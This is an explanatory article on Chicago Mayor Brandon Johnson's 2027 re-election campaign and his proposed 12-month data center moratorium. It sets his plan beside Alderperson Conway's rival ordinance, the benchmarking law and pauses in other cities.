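# Brandon Johnson's 2027 re-election campaign and the fight over data centers in Chicago

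## The mayor, the election and Chicago's data centers

Brandon Johnson, the mayor of Chicago, is running for a second four-year term in the election of February 23, 2027. He launched his campaign on September 13, 2026. Ten days later, he and three members of the City Council introduced an ordinance that would halt construction of new data centers and material expansion of existing ones for one year (Talamonti, *Illinois Quick Hits*, 2026).

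Data centers are buildings that house computer servers with their power supply and cooling. Cloud computing and AI both run on them. As AI has grown, people in many parts of the country have come to oppose having a data center nearby, mostly over electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. The title of Talking Points Memo's *Chicago Mayor Bets on Political Potency Of Data Center Resistance* (2026) presents the ordinance as an election wager. It may well be one, but whether it is sound policy does not depend on what its author hopes to gain from it.

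### The mayor and the council

Johnson is 50 and lives in Austin, a neighborhood on the West Side. He taught in the city's public schools, worked as an organizer for the Chicago Teachers Union and then won a seat on the Cook County Board of Commissioners. In April 2023 he was elected mayor, defeating Paul Vallas, a former chief executive of the Chicago Public Schools. The speaker who introduced him on victory night called him the protégé of Karen Lewis, the teachers union's late president, according to Rev's *Brandon Johnson Delivers Victory Speech After Winning the Chicago Mayoral Election Transcript* (2023).

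Johnson has struggled with the council since. He failed to deliver on his promise to tax the rich, and council members then passed a city budget without his blessing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Mayor Losing Grip on City as Rivals Build War Chest* (2026). At a signing ceremony the following August, an alderperson (one of the council's 50 elected members, each representing a ward) held out a chair for him. "Finally, I've got an alderman that has my back," Johnson joked, as quoted in Sheridan's Chicago Tribune report, *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson signs data center order and pushes City Council*.

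Those relations matter because the mayor can do only part of what he wants on data centers by himself. A Chicago mayor runs the city's departments and can direct them by executive order, which takes effect without a vote. Johnson signed such an order at that August ceremony. It directs departments to evaluate air pollution from data centers more strictly, add noise restrictions and examine water and electricity use more closely. As Sheridan points out, it does not cap or ban construction.

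Even a temporary ban on data centers requires an ordinance passed by a majority of the city council, as does a change to the zoning code. The mayor can propose ordinances, lobby for them, and veto them (two-thirds of the council can override him), but he cannot pass them himself. His moratorium therefore depends on the council, which had acted independently of him on the budget the winter before.

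### How Chicago elects a mayor

The election is nonpartisan, with no party primaries and no party labels on the ballot. All qualifying candidates run in the first round on February 23, 2027, according to CBS News' *Who is running for mayor of Chicago in the 2027 municipal elections?* A candidate who gets more than half the vote wins. Otherwise, the top two meet in a runoff on April 6.

The first round of the 2023 election, on February 28, sent Johnson and Vallas to a runoff on April 4, according to an editor's note in People's Tribune's *Chicago Mayoral Candidate Brandon Johnson* (2023). Johnson came second in the first round with a little over a fifth of the vote, then won the runoff.

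That history matters to the data center fight because candidates need different support in each round. In a crowded first round, a candidate can advance with a committed minority. At least 14 people had declared for 2027 by September 23, according to Talking Points Memo, which expected the number to fall once the deadline for nominating petitions passed in late October. In a field that large, an issue that moves a few percent of voters could decide who reaches the runoff. The runoff winner needs a majority of everyone who turns out, including people who have never thought about data centers.

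### The launch on September 13

Early on a Sunday morning, Johnson posted a video in which he promised to make life in Chicago more affordable and said "we are just getting started." He held a campaign rally that afternoon at the DuSable Black History Museum and Education Center on the South Side. Thousands of people came, according to The TRiiBE's *Read Mayor Brandon Johnson’s full speech from his reelection campaign launch* (2026).

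He had already described the race to Walden (2026), in *‘Billionaires vs. Brandon’*, as "billionaires versus Brandon and Brandon's coalition," and said that the people who had closed schools, shut mental health clinics and starved the South and West Sides of investment wanted City Hall back. In an interview with WTTW News, the city's public broadcaster (*Mayor Brandon Johnson Launches Reelection Campaign, Vowing to ‘We Can’t Go Backward’*, 2026), he set the "corporate class" against the working class, accused his rivals of wanting to close schools and "militarize our streets," and promised more mental health clinics and new uses for closed school buildings. He also conceded that he would have to win as an underdog, as he had the first time. Lum (2026), in *'More work to do'*, reported that his disadvantages included a shortage of campaign funds and a crowded field.

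Data centers don't appear in any of these lines, or in the one-sentence case for re-election on the campaign's website, Brandon Johnson for Mayor of Chicago, which is about investment in people and neighborhoods and an affordable city. The subject may still have come up at the rally, but Johnson plainly did not choose to lead with it. It fits easily into a campaign against corporations and the cost of living, though, because many people blame data centers for their electricity bills. Sheridan had said in August, before Johnson was a candidate, that the issue could give him a message for voters and some rare common ground with his critics on the council.

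Johnson launched his campaign on Sunday, September 13, ten days before the ordinance. WTTW News and Lum both reported the launch that day, and CBS News' *Will Mayor Brandon Johnson run for re-election?* had reported weeks earlier that his political organization was inviting supporters to a "special announcement" on September 13. Talking Points Memo, writing on Wednesday, September 23, put the launch "last Sunday," which could be read as September 20. Johnson had called for a moratorium on August 11, before he had said whether he would run.

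### What a data center is, and what Chicago has

A data center contains mostly server racks, heavy electrical equipment and cooling systems (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Most local complaints stem from how these work together. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so the cooling has to run as long as they do. Fans and chillers make noise, and some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water. Customers also expect uninterrupted service, so the building needs backup generators for when the grid fails. These usually burn diesel. Inside Climate News' *Chicago Mayor Seeks to Curb Health and Environmental Impacts of Data Centers* reports that residents worry the exhaust will add to the pollution in neighborhoods that already have too much of it.

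Data centers vary widely in size, which is usually measured by electrical load in megawatts. A downtown facility may draw tens of megawatts and do "last mile" work, handling data close to the offices and people who use it so that their connections are faster. A hyperscale data center, the kind that the biggest cloud and AI companies build, can draw hundreds of megawatts. Water use also varies widely. According to city records cited in WTTW News' *Johnson Calls for Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a typical data center uses around 300,000 gallons a day and a hyperscale one uses about 5 million.

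Chicago has no hyperscale data center, though a 2025 proposal would put one at the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, a $1 billion quantum computing campus on the Southeast Side. Sheridan notes that hyperscale developers are more likely to build outside the city limits. A city moratorium would therefore mostly affect buildings much smaller than the ones in the national news. Each building it stopped would have done less harm than a hyperscale campus and brought in less money, which weakens the larger claims on both sides.

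The city says Chicago has 39 data centers, and nearly everyone in the present dispute uses that number. Axios' *Gauging the eco effects of Illinois data centers* (2025) reports more than 160 in Chicago, out of at least 222 in Illinois. The two figures probably measure different things. Industry listings often treat "Chicago" as a market that includes suburbs such as Elk Grove Village, where many of the region's data centers are, and they may count several facilities in one building separately. The city's figure is more useful for a city ordinance, though it is unclear what it leaves out.

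In most commercial areas of Chicago, an owner can open a data center without special approval from city officials, according to records that WTTW News cites. The law firm DLA Piper's *Chicago Executive Order establishes timeline for additional data center regulation* (2026) explains that the tougher review in the mayor's executive order applies to projects that need a new "planned development," a form of zoning approval that the council grants to large projects one at a time. A data center that fits the existing commercial zoning may never need that approval, so it could avoid the tougher review. It would still face the order's new conditions if it had equipment that requires an air pollution permit, but nobody would have to assess whether the neighborhood or the grid could cope with it.

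### The example of 300 W. Adams St.

The fight over data centers reached downtown with a plan to turn the lower half of a 12-story office building at 300 W. Adams St., near Willis Tower, into a data center. The building dates from 1927, has a terra-cotta front, and has been a Chicago landmark since 2009. Danny Ecker described the plan in a Crain's Chicago Business article reprinted in Preservation Chicago's *THREATENED*. The remaining office tenants would move to floors seven through twelve. Builders would partly fill in an interior light court to make full floors of levels two through six, which would hold the servers. A shop space on the ground floor would become a vault for equipment from ComEd, the electric utility. Ten backup generators would stand on new steel supports on the roof.

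The maximum load would be 50 megawatts. The developer, Igor Gabal, calls that modest, and it is small compared with a hyperscale campus. But it is large enough to reach the threshold for ComEd's special tariffs for large-demand projects, under which customers fund the early engineering and materials, according to DLA Piper.

Gabal defends the conversion on economic grounds. A venture he leads bought the 240,000-square-foot building for $4 million in 2023, after the pandemic had emptied much of the Loop, the city's central business district. He told a city committee that he had considered apartments and a hotel, that nobody wants to lease older office space of this class, and that no other industry would invest what the building needs. Preservation Chicago, which campaigns for historic buildings, disagrees. It says the building is physically sound and the trouble is financial: an earlier owner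 paid $51 million in 2012, separated the building from the land, and in 2021 surrendered the building but kept the land and a 99-year ground lease whose rent keeps rising. The group would like to see housing there and is happy for data centers to go into old industrial buildings instead. Its director, Ward Miller, called the conversion a "dangerous precedent" for other landmarks.

Electricity bills and water have played little part in either side's argument or in the city's review. The Permit Review Committee of the Commission on Chicago Landmarks approved the plan on August 6 and sent it to the full commission. ABC7 Chicago's *Committee approves plan to convert part of landmark Loop office building* (2026) also reported the approval. Committee members acknowledged concerns about heat from the new equipment but said the matter was outside their authority. The plan for a 50-megawatt data center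 downtown got its first public hearing because the building is a landmark, and it might not have had one if the building were an ordinary office block.

### From the working group's report to the ordinance

- July 2026: The Sustainable Data Centers Working Group, a city panel of department leaders, environmental activists and industry leaders, published its recommendations.
- July 2026: Alderperson Maria Hadden, who chairs the council's environment committee, introduced an ordinance to make data centers disclose their energy and water use.
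- August 6: The landmarks commission's Permit Review Committee approved the plan for 300 W. Adams St.
- August 11: Johnson signed the executive order on data centers and called on the council to pass a moratorium.
- September 1: The environment committee approved an ordinance adding data centers to benchmarking, the yearly reporting of a building's energy use to the city, according to The Daily Line's *Environment committee advances ordinance to opt data centers into city energy benchmarking* (2026).
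- September 13: Johnson launched his campaign for a second term.
- September 23: Johnson and three council members introduced the 12-month moratorium, which went to the council alongside a rival ordinance, as Kaufmann reported in *Chicago mayor proposes 12-month moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

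## Johnson's case for a one-year pause

Johnson argues that Chicago wrote its rules before modern data centers existed, so they don't fit any project that goes ahead now. He wants the city to stop approving data centers, write better rules and then resume approvals. He made this case when he signed the executive order on August 11, and made much the same case six weeks later when he introduced the ordinance.

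The fullest official version of Johnson's case is the city's August announcement, reprinted in Chicago Defender's *Chicago Mayor Johnson calls for data center moratorium*. In it the administration blames an "outdated regulatory framework" and promises that the pause will last only while the city replaces it. Angela Tovar, the city's chief sustainability officer and environment commissioner, says the old rules no longer work because earlier data centers affected their neighbors less than modern ones do. Her explanation is plausible for Chicago. Most of the city's 39 data centers are in or near downtown, and they either serve a single company or rent space to many customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Chicago Mayor Signs City Executive Order Creating Enhanced Regulatory Review* (2026).

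Johnson claims the city has the right to set the terms on which the data center industry builds, but he doesn't say he is against data centers. "Chicago is open for business, but we are not for sale," he said in the September statement that Kaufmann quotes, which also welcomed investment and jobs. Sheridan reported that when reporters pressed him in August on whether he was hurting business, he answered that protecting the city's access to the Great Lakes came first.

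Johnson's case for pausing construction is strong on where data centers go and how big they are, because a new zoning rule normally applies only to later projects. A building that was lawful when it opened can carry on as before, so if Chicago decides next year that large data centers don't belong beside homes, the decision will come too late for any that opened this year. The case is much weaker on diesel exhaust and fan noise, because the city can tighten the conditions on equipment that is already running, as Johnson's own executive order does.

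### What the executive order does

Order 2026-5, formally titled "Protecting Chicagoans' Clean Water, Clean Air, Energy Affordability, and Quality of Life," took effect immediately.

The order first addresses air pollution. Backup generators and some other equipment need an air pollution control permit from the city. Under the order, Tovar attaches conditions to those permits to limit the soot and other fine particles, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide that diesel generators emit. Greenberg Traurig and DLA Piper both read the order as requiring Tovar to impose conditions, but Foley & Lardner's *Chicago Mayor Brandon Johnson Signs Protecting Chicagoans’ Clean Water, Clean Air* (2026) says that Tovar "may" impose them. The firms agree that Tovar must publish rules on the subject, and that data center owners will have to show that they comply when they apply for their certificates of operation.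 Owners apply every year, so the order also reaches Chicago's existing data centers.

The city's code already limits noise from fixed machinery. The order also requires Tovar to review how those limits work for cooling equipment and generators, then publish rules for enforcing them at data centers.

The third part is a wider review of large projects that need a planned development. When a developer applies for a planned development that includes a data center, the planning commissioner must promptly notify four other departments: Buildings, Business Affairs and Consumer Protection, Environment, and Water Management. Each has 60 days to recommend conditions in writing. The planning commissioner must consider the project's demand for electricity and water, its backup power, emissions and noise, its effect on traffic and emergency services, and how much it would add to the neighborhood's existing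 burdens. Every condition the departments identify then goes into the ordinance that the council votes on.

This sets no numerical limits, though it sounds demanding and will probably slow some projects down. The city hasn't decided how many megawatts or gallons would be too many, so a developer can't look up a limit. Greenberg Traurig also complains, from the developer's side, that nobody can plan around permanent standards that don't exist yet.

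The order also creates the Data Centers Task Force (formally the Interdepartmental Data Center Environment and Community Protection Task Force) to write those standards. Tovar and the mayor's chief of policy co-chair it, and its members come from the departments of Buildings, Environment, Planning and Development, Technology and Innovation, and Water Management. Starting from the recommendations that the Sustainable Data Centers Working Group published in July, it must draft amendments to the city's code and rules on permits, licenses, zoning and reporting. Unlike the working group, the task force consists entirely of city officials, who must consider the views of residents, experts and "stakeholders" but don't have to give them a vote.

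The order has "energy affordability" in its title but does little about electricity bills. Departments can consider how much power a planned development would use, but the state regulator, the Illinois Commerce Commission, oversees rates. In March, the commission opened an investigation into protecting customers from the costs of large users. The city is taking part, according to DLA Piper.

### The deadlines

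DLA Piper's timetable for the order lists about October 10 for the departments' recommendations on planned developments, about November 9 for the air and noise rules, and March 15, 2027 for the task force.

The October 10 deadline is probably a misreading. DLA Piper counts 60 days from the signing of the order, which implies that the departments had to give the city one set of general conditions. Greenberg Traurig and Foley & Lardner both describe a 60-day period for each project, and Greenberg Traurig says it begins when an application arrives. That fits the purpose better, since a department can hardly recommend conditions for a project it hasn't seen. On this reading, there was no citywide deadline on October 10, and a developer who applies in January would get an answer in March.

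The November 9 deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether Tovar published the air and noise rules in time. Johnson may have given Tovar longer, as the order lets him do, and the rules must also go through a public notice process. The Chicago City Clerk's *Executive Orders* lists three later orders from Johnson, none of them on data centers, but he may not need a new order to grant an extension. The deadline is a fairer test of his administration than the fate of the ordinance, because Johnson can make his own environment commissioner publish rules, while a moratorium needs the council's approval.

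The task force must give the mayor its recommendations and the draft regulations by March 15. Johnson can move this date too, as long as the new date fits the timing of any moratorium the council passes.

### What the ordinance adds

In the August order, Johnson asked the council for a "narrowly tailored, time-limited moratorium" and left the details for later. Greenberg Traurig noted at the time that the order didn't specify how long the pause would last, what counts as a "material expansion" of an existing data center, who would be exempt, or what would happen to projects already under way.

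The September 23 ordinance sets a 12-month moratorium. Johnson's three co-sponsors are Maria Hadden, Leni Manaa-Hoppenworth and Lamont Robinson, the alderperson who had held out the chair for him in August. Neither Talamonti nor Kaufmann reports a definition, an exemption or a rule for projects already under way. Those details could change the moratorium's effect more than its length would.

"Material expansion" is the hardest term to define, because an operator who replaces old servers with denser ones may draw far more power in the same building. If the council measured expansion by floor area, the pause would not cover that change. Measuring it in megawatts would, but then a routine equipment replacement might need the city's permission. The council could also count generators or cooling units, which would track the complaints about fumes and noise more closely than floor area or megawatts.

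The council would also have to decide which projects to exempt from the pause. Hospitals, universities and trading firms all have server rooms, and the council presumably doesn't mean to stop a hospital from adding one. In 2025, developers proposed a hyperscale data center for the quantum campus. Exempting that site would allow the biggest project anyone has publicly proposed for the city.

The project at 400 S. LaSalle St. in the Loop shows how hard it can be to distinguish finishing a project from expanding it. In early July, its owners, GI Partners and Legacy Investing, got the city's approval for $51.1 million of infrastructure work there. *Chicago’s top construction permits* (Whalen and Elo, 2026) lists the work, the second of the project's three phases, among the week's data center conversions. If the third phase still needs a permit when a moratorium begins, the owners would say they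 are finishing something the city has already approved, and an opponent would call it a material expansion. Only the wording of the ordinance or a judge could settle the dispute.

The order and the ordinance also have a flaw in how they fit together. The order's wider review of planned developments ends automatically once a moratorium takes effect, which the administration presents as the council's ordinance replacing the mayor's temporary measure. This isn't a problem for projects the moratorium blocks, since there is nothing to review. But projects it exempts would no longer face the wider review either, unless the ordinance supplied its own. The review also wouldn't resume when the 12 months ran out, because the moratorium cancels it outright. If the council hadn't passed permanent rules by then, planned developments would return to the process that Johnson calls outdated, with only the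 new air and noise rules added.

### What would happen to 300 W. Adams St.

The plan to fill the lower floors of this Loop landmark with servers has advanced since the developer, Igor Gabal, took it to the city. *Chilled AI 300 W Adams*, a listing in the industry directory Data Center Map, reports that the investment firm Strategic Value Partners has signed a deal to join him.

If the council never passes a moratorium, only the executive order would apply. The conversion would then face departmental review and a council vote only if it needs a new planned development, which is uncertain because it reuses an existing building. If it does need one, four departments would have 60 days to recommend conditions, and the council would vote on the result.

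Either way, Gabal would have to comply with the air and noise rules. The ten backup generators planned for the roof almost certainly need air permits, and Tovar could require cleaner engines or exhaust filters as a condition. The cooling equipment would have to meet the noise rules, and the operator would have to show every year that the generators still complied with their permits. These requirements would add to the project's cost but would not stop it or reduce its 50-megawatt load.

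If the council passes the ordinance before Gabal has his permits, his project would count as a new data center because the building doesn't contain one yet, and the definition of "material expansion" wouldn't matter. He might argue that converting an old office building isn't construction of a new data center, but a moratorium that exempted conversions would miss much of what developers want to do downtown. Without protection for projects under way, he would have to wait a year while paying a rising ground rent, then build to standards that haven't been written yet.

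The council could instead protect any project that already has a building permit, in which case the outcome would depend on how quickly the developer gets one. If it protected any project with an application on file, he would probably go ahead. If he also needed a planned development, he would then be better off than under the order alone, because the moratorium would have ended the departments' wider review.

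Illinois courts might protect Gabal even if the council didn't. They have long held that an owner who spends substantial sums in good faith, relying on a permit or the likelihood of getting one, can keep the right to build when the rules change. Gabal could point to the money he has spent on plans and the building. The city could reply that the mayor's August call for a moratorium was fair warning, at least for anything he spent afterward.

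That warning also creates a problem for the city. Johnson announced in August that he wanted to stop new data centers, but he had no power to stop them. Developers with half-finished plans have had a reason to apply quickly ever since, and the longer the council takes, the more projects may be far enough along to claim protection. Bill Conway, the alderperson behind the rival ordinance, said in September that the mayor's proposal "risks months if not years of debate and litigation" while data centers keep building. Lawsuits seem likely if the ordinance has no clear rule for projects under way. When asked whether his administration had assessed that risk, Johnson said only that his team constantly considers how its policies would stand up to a legal challenge, according to *Proposed Chicago data center pause has taxpayer implications* (Talamonti, 2026).

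Governor JB Pritzker has given Johnson some political cover. Pritzker doesn't want to stop data centers from being built, but he told reporters the day after the ordinance appeared that communities can refuse them and should if they don't want them. Johnson can also point to other cities. Kaufmann counts at least half a dozen large American cities that have halted or restricted new data centers while they consider new regulations, including Seattle, Baltimore and Cleveland. Several smaller cities in Illinois have paused them too. Such measures are common, but any particular ordinance could still be struck down in court.

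### The task force reports after the first vote

The task force's draft is due on March 15, almost three weeks after the first round of voting. Voters in that round may therefore know that Johnson wants strong rules for data centers but not what those rules would be.

The pause is convenient for Johnson because it lets him campaign against the industry's excesses without committing to a specific limit. A limit on megawatts might anger the building trades, and a loose one might anger residents who want data centers stopped. It is fair to suspect from the timing that he is stalling until the election, since he set the March date himself and can push it back. Conway's published criticism is about delay but doesn't go quite that far, and Talking Points Memo, which called the proposal a bet on the politics of data centers, was describing ambition more than stalling.

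The administration says it is moving quickly on something new. Johnson said in August that he wanted to "get as out front of this matter as fast as we possibly can." Tovar described a few months of work with city departments on stricter environmental and zoning rules, alongside an effort to get the moratorium through the council, according to Inside Climate News. When a council member sent the ordinance to the Rules Committee in September, instead of to a joint hearing of the zoning and environment committees, Johnson called that member "corporate-aligned" and said he remained committed to the pause. His remarks suggest that if anyone is stalling, it is his opponents.

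The dates partly support Johnson's case. A 2024 ordinance created the working group long before this campaign, and the group spent 18 months on its review. Johnson signed his order within weeks of its final report. Seven months is not obviously a long time to turn that report into changes to a large city's zoning, licensing and permit rules. The air and noise rules were due in November, well before anyone votes. If Johnson reaches the April 6 runoff, the task force's draft will come out three weeks before it, and he would have to defend the details to a larger and more skeptical electorate. If he only wanted to keep the subject vague until he was re-elected, he would have picked a date after April 6.

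So the schedule doesn't show bad faith. It would look worse if Johnson postponed the March date into the spring or turned out to have neglected the November rules.

Whatever Johnson's motives, the timing of the pause would also almost certainly leave the permanent rules to the next city council. If the current council votes this winter for a 12-month moratorium on new data centers starting in January 2027, it would last until January 2028. The mayor's office and all 50 council seats are on the ballot in February 2027, and the next mayoral term begins that May. A new mayor could ignore the task force's draft or withdraw the order that created it.

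## Council members who want rules without a pause

Bill Conway, the alderperson for the 34th Ward, which includes part of the West Loop, wants the council to start regulating data centers now instead of halting them for a year first. He agrees with Johnson that data centers do harm. In the statement Kaufmann quotes, Conway blames them for pollution and rising utility bills, and complains that they go up with "zero community input." But he objects to the time a moratorium would take, arguing that the council would have to debate it, developers might well sue, and construction would continue in the meantime. He made the same argument to constituents in his newsletter, *September Updates From City Hall* (2026), where he promised his own ordinance would apply "immediately."

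The delay matters because developers can already build data centers in most commercial areas without special approval, and they can keep doing so while the council argues.

### What Conway's ordinance requires

Conway would make data centers planned developments in every zoning district that allows them. He would also require a community review, add environmental enforcement, and ban data centers from some districts that now allow them. The newsletter doesn't name those districts or describe the added enforcement.

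The planned development requirement would probably have the biggest effect. A developer who needs a planned development must apply to the planning department, go through a public hearing before the Chicago Plan Commission, and then win votes in the council's zoning committee and the full council. Neighbors can speak, and the city can attach conditions.

Conway's ordinance would also make Johnson's executive order much stronger, although the two are promoting rival measures. The largest gap in the order is that its four-department review covers only planned developments, and the ordinance would classify every new data center as a planned development. The review would provide the technical assessment that Conway's ordinance needs.

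Johnson's moratorium would stop quiet, efficient data centers along with noisy ones for 12 months, and then lapse. Conway's ordinance would let developers of either kind apply right away, so the council could approve a project before the city has decided how much power or water use is too much. But Conway describes no end date for his requirements, so they would remain in force after the moratorium lapsed, even if the next council never adopted the task force's rules.

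Conway's ordinance would have the council decide each project separately. By long custom, the council defers to the local alderperson on zoning, so the ordinance could give each of the 50 members something close to a veto over data centers in their own ward. Residents whose alderperson is accommodating to developers would get a hearing but not necessarily any protection. Developers would have no published limit to design for, which is already a weakness of Johnson's order.

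Igor Gabal would need a public hearing and a council vote to build at 300 W. Adams St. if Conway's ordinance passed before Gabal had secured the right to do so. He wouldn't have to wait a year, unless the building is in a district where Conway wants a ban. The review could also cover the heat from the new equipment, which the landmarks committee said in August was outside its authority.

### The reporting law that passed

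The council has passed one of the three data center measures, Maria Hadden's benchmarking ordinance. It did so on September 23, the day Johnson and Conway introduced theirs, according to WTTW News' *Energy Benchmarks, Possible Moratorium Among the Topics Driving Chicago’s Data Center Discussion* (2026). The city already required owners of large buildings, generally 50,000 square feet or more, to report their energy use every year, but it exempted data centers. Hadden's ordinance removes the exemption. Supporters want the reports to show how efficiently data centers use energy and how much water they consume. The city's working group had made the change one of its key recommendations.

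Reporting alone doesn't limit anything, but the city can't sensibly choose a limit on megawatts or gallons until it knows what its existing data centers use. Chicago's benchmarking reports are normally due on June 1, so the first figures will probably arrive after the task force's March 15 deadline, and officials may have to write the permanent standards without them. That gives Johnson a fair argument for a long pause, because the city would have at least one round of reports before a 12-month moratorium ran out.

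Hadden said in August that her measure "works with" the mayor's order. When reporters asked whether Johnson was intruding on the council's territory, she answered, according to Sheridan, that she had started with something straightforward that could start right away, and that it was great to see the mayor do what he could. The two measures fit together because the order deals with pollution, noise and the review of large projects, while Hadden's ordinance collects figures from buildings already running.

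Unlike Conway, she supports the pause. She is one of the moratorium's three council sponsors, according to Talamonti, so she evidently sees reporting as a first step rather than a substitute for a moratorium.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, did not oppose the benchmarking ordinance or the executive order. Brad Tietz, who handles its state government affairs in the Midwest, told WTTW News that the city and the industry could have agreed on regulations "pretty quickly" without a moratorium. The group's position supports Conway's view that the city doesn't need a pause to adopt rules. It also suggests that the city's measures so far put little burden on the industry, which might object more to Conway's district bans.

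### Both proposals go to the Rules Committee

Johnson wanted a joint committee hearing on the moratorium, which would have had at least one sympathetic chair, Hadden of the environment committee. Instead, two council members sent the proposal to the Rules Committee as soon as Johnson's allies introduced it, WTTW News reported. Chicago council members have long used this tactic. When members call for different committees to take up a new proposal, the council's rules send it to the Rules Committee, which can take months to decide where it goes next.

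WTTW News doesn't name the two members or give their reasons. Johnson blamed a single "corporate-aligned" member, whom Talamonti doesn't name either, so the mayor's charge is impossible to check. The members may have wanted to protect the industry, preferred Conway's approach, or distrusted Johnson.

Conway's ordinance also went to the Rules Committee, and he told constituents that his colleagues were trying to "bury this in committee." Someone friendly to the industry may have wanted to stop both proposals, which would fit Johnson's account. It is just as possible that each proposal's supporters blocked the other.

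The referral delays the moratorium but doesn't end it, because a majority of the council can vote to pull a stalled measure out of committee. Johnson could probably do that with 26 firm votes for the pause, but he may not have them. WTTW News reported that all but one of the council members voted in 2024 for a measure encouraging data centers to come to Chicago, though it added that the politics had changed a great deal since then. Neither the moratorium nor Conway's ordinance appears to have had a hearing or a vote by early December.

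Conway offered his ordinance as the faster option, but it seems to have spent as long in the Rules Committee as the moratorium has.

### How far lawsuits could delay a pause

Conway warns in a newsletter that litigation could delay the moratorium "for months or years." That would happen only if a judge blocked the moratorium early on, or if fear of a lawsuit made council members hesitate to pass it. A city law otherwise stays in force while someone challenges it, so most developers who sued would have to observe the pause while they waited for a ruling. The case could easily outlast the 12-month pause.

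The US Supreme Court ruled in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a temporary halt on building does not automatically amount to taking the owners' property, which would require the government to pay them. The moratoriums in that case had stopped building around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Johnson's proposed moratorium would last exactly one year, so an extension would be harder to defend.

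The more serious risk comes from developers who have already spent heavily on a project and can claim a right to finish it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies in August to consider how exposed their approvals and deals might be. But Conway's ordinance carries the same risk. An owner who bought a building because the zoning allowed a data center there would lose that use permanently if Conway banned data centers from the district, while the moratorium would delay the owner for a year. Council members who reject the moratorium for fear of lawsuits should also worry about the district bans.

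Aurora, a suburb west of Chicago and the second-largest city in Illinois, kept its pause in place for the full 180 days without a court cutting it short. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers with expensive buildings in the Loop might fight a pause harder.

### How pauses have worked in other cities

Sheridan, citing the news service Heatmap Pro, reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities across the country had blocked or severely restricted data centers by this summer, and that more than 200 others were considering it. Sheridan also reports that 13 Illinois towns have passed moratoriums or restrictive ordinances. The national total combines outright halts with strict rules, so it is good evidence that local resistance is common, but not that Johnson's method is better than Conway's or the reverse.

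Aurora is the closest comparison. In September 2025, its council voted 10-1 to stop accepting or approving applications for data centers and warehouses, including expansions of existing ones (The Real Deal, *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints*, 2025). The pause was due to end on March 23, 2026. The council approved permanent rules on March 24, and city staff had already invoked a 30-day extension in case members needed longer (City of Aurora, *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers*, 2026). Aurora needed six months for this work, and Johnson wants a year. Aurora's mayor, John Laesch, later told residents of West Chicago that the new rules let the city "better define and control what comes in" (Daily Herald, 2026).

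Aurora also shows that Conway has reason to worry about projects already in line. Developers filed two applications just before the pause took effect, when the city had five working data centers and had granted zoning approval to five more, according to The Real Deal's *Suburban pushback slows Chicago's data center boom* (2025). After the council adopted the rules, Weilbacher (2026), in *Aurora passes stringent rules on data center developments*, counted five working data centers, five in development and two applications under review. These numbers were the same as before the pause, which had delayed the two late applications but not stopped them.

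But those developers may have gained little by hurrying. The ordinance text published by the City of Aurora (2026) applies the standards for new data centers to any project that lacked zoning approval on March 25, 2026. If the two applications under review were the two that developers had rushed in, they would have to meet the new standards. The five projects with zoning approval are exempt from most of those standards, but every data center in Aurora must report its energy and water use each year, and replacement generators and chillers must meet the standards for new sites. Chicago could copy the replacement rule, which would reach existing buildings gradually without anyone having to decide whether new equipment counts as a "material expansion."

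Milwaukee's experience is harder to reconcile with Conway's position. The city had planned to write rules, but the work was delayed until at least October. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic then began pushing for a moratorium so that developers couldn't submit proposals before the rules existed (Urban Milwaukee, *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*). The council unanimously passed one on October 13 (Jannene, 2026, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*), before the rules were finished.

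Something similar happened in Indianapolis. In May the City-County Council unanimously called for a data center moratorium until the city adopted standards, but its resolution was only a recommendation to the commission that makes zoning decisions, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026). By July 1, the city was moving ahead with a special zoning district for data centers and no pause, Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026) reported. Council President Maggie Lewis then amended a zoning ordinance to bar new approvals until as late as December 31, 2027, and a committee sent it to the full council with the mayor's support, according to Indy Politics' *Data Center Moratorium Clears Committee, Heads to Full Council* (2026).

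Rule-writing that starts with a mayor's order, as Chicago's did, can be slow. In September 2025, St. Louis Mayor Cara Spencer told city departments to draft a framework. The planning commission was still considering the zoning text in 2026, according to the city's *Proposed Data Center Regulations*.

Conway could fairly reply that Milwaukee and St. Louis were trying to write new standards, while he would mostly send data centers through a review that Chicago already has. Cleveland supports his case better. Its proposed moratorium was delayed while developers kept submitting plans, according to NEOtrans' *Cleveland’s proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology*. In September, however, Kaufmann listed Cleveland among the cities that had halted or restricted new data centers.

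### Which data centers a pause should cover

Johnson's moratorium would apply to data centers of more than 1,000 square feet that devote more than 20% of their floor space to servers, according to WTTW News. The 20% threshold should exclude most hospitals and universities, whose server rooms take up a small part of the building. A trading firm might still be covered if the city measured the firm's own offices instead of the whole building. The size threshold excludes almost no data centers, since 1,000 square feet is about the size of a two-bedroom apartment.

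Minneapolis set a much higher size threshold than Chicago's proposal. Its council voted 8-5 in May for a six-month halt on new data centers larger than 350,000 square feet and deliberately exempted smaller ones downtown, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026). That halt would not have stopped Gabal's project, because the whole building at 300 W. Adams St. has 240,000 square feet. Chicago's moratorium would cover it because servers would fill five of the 12 floors.

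Seattle's council also had very large projects in mind when it passed an emergency moratorium to develop safeguards around "mega AI data centers," according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. In an accompanying resolution, the council told city departments to study the effects on the grid, water, utility rates, jobs and health. Seattle can act on the findings about rates because it owns its electric utility, but Chicago can't do the same with ComEd, whose rates the state regulates.

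A high threshold would make a moratorium easier to defend in Chicago, but the moratorium would have little effect. The city has no hyperscale data centers, and the complaints about noise and diesel exhaust come from smaller ones in and around downtown. To address those complaints, Johnson would need a low threshold, but he would then have to justify delaying projects that Minneapolis considered harmless enough to exempt.

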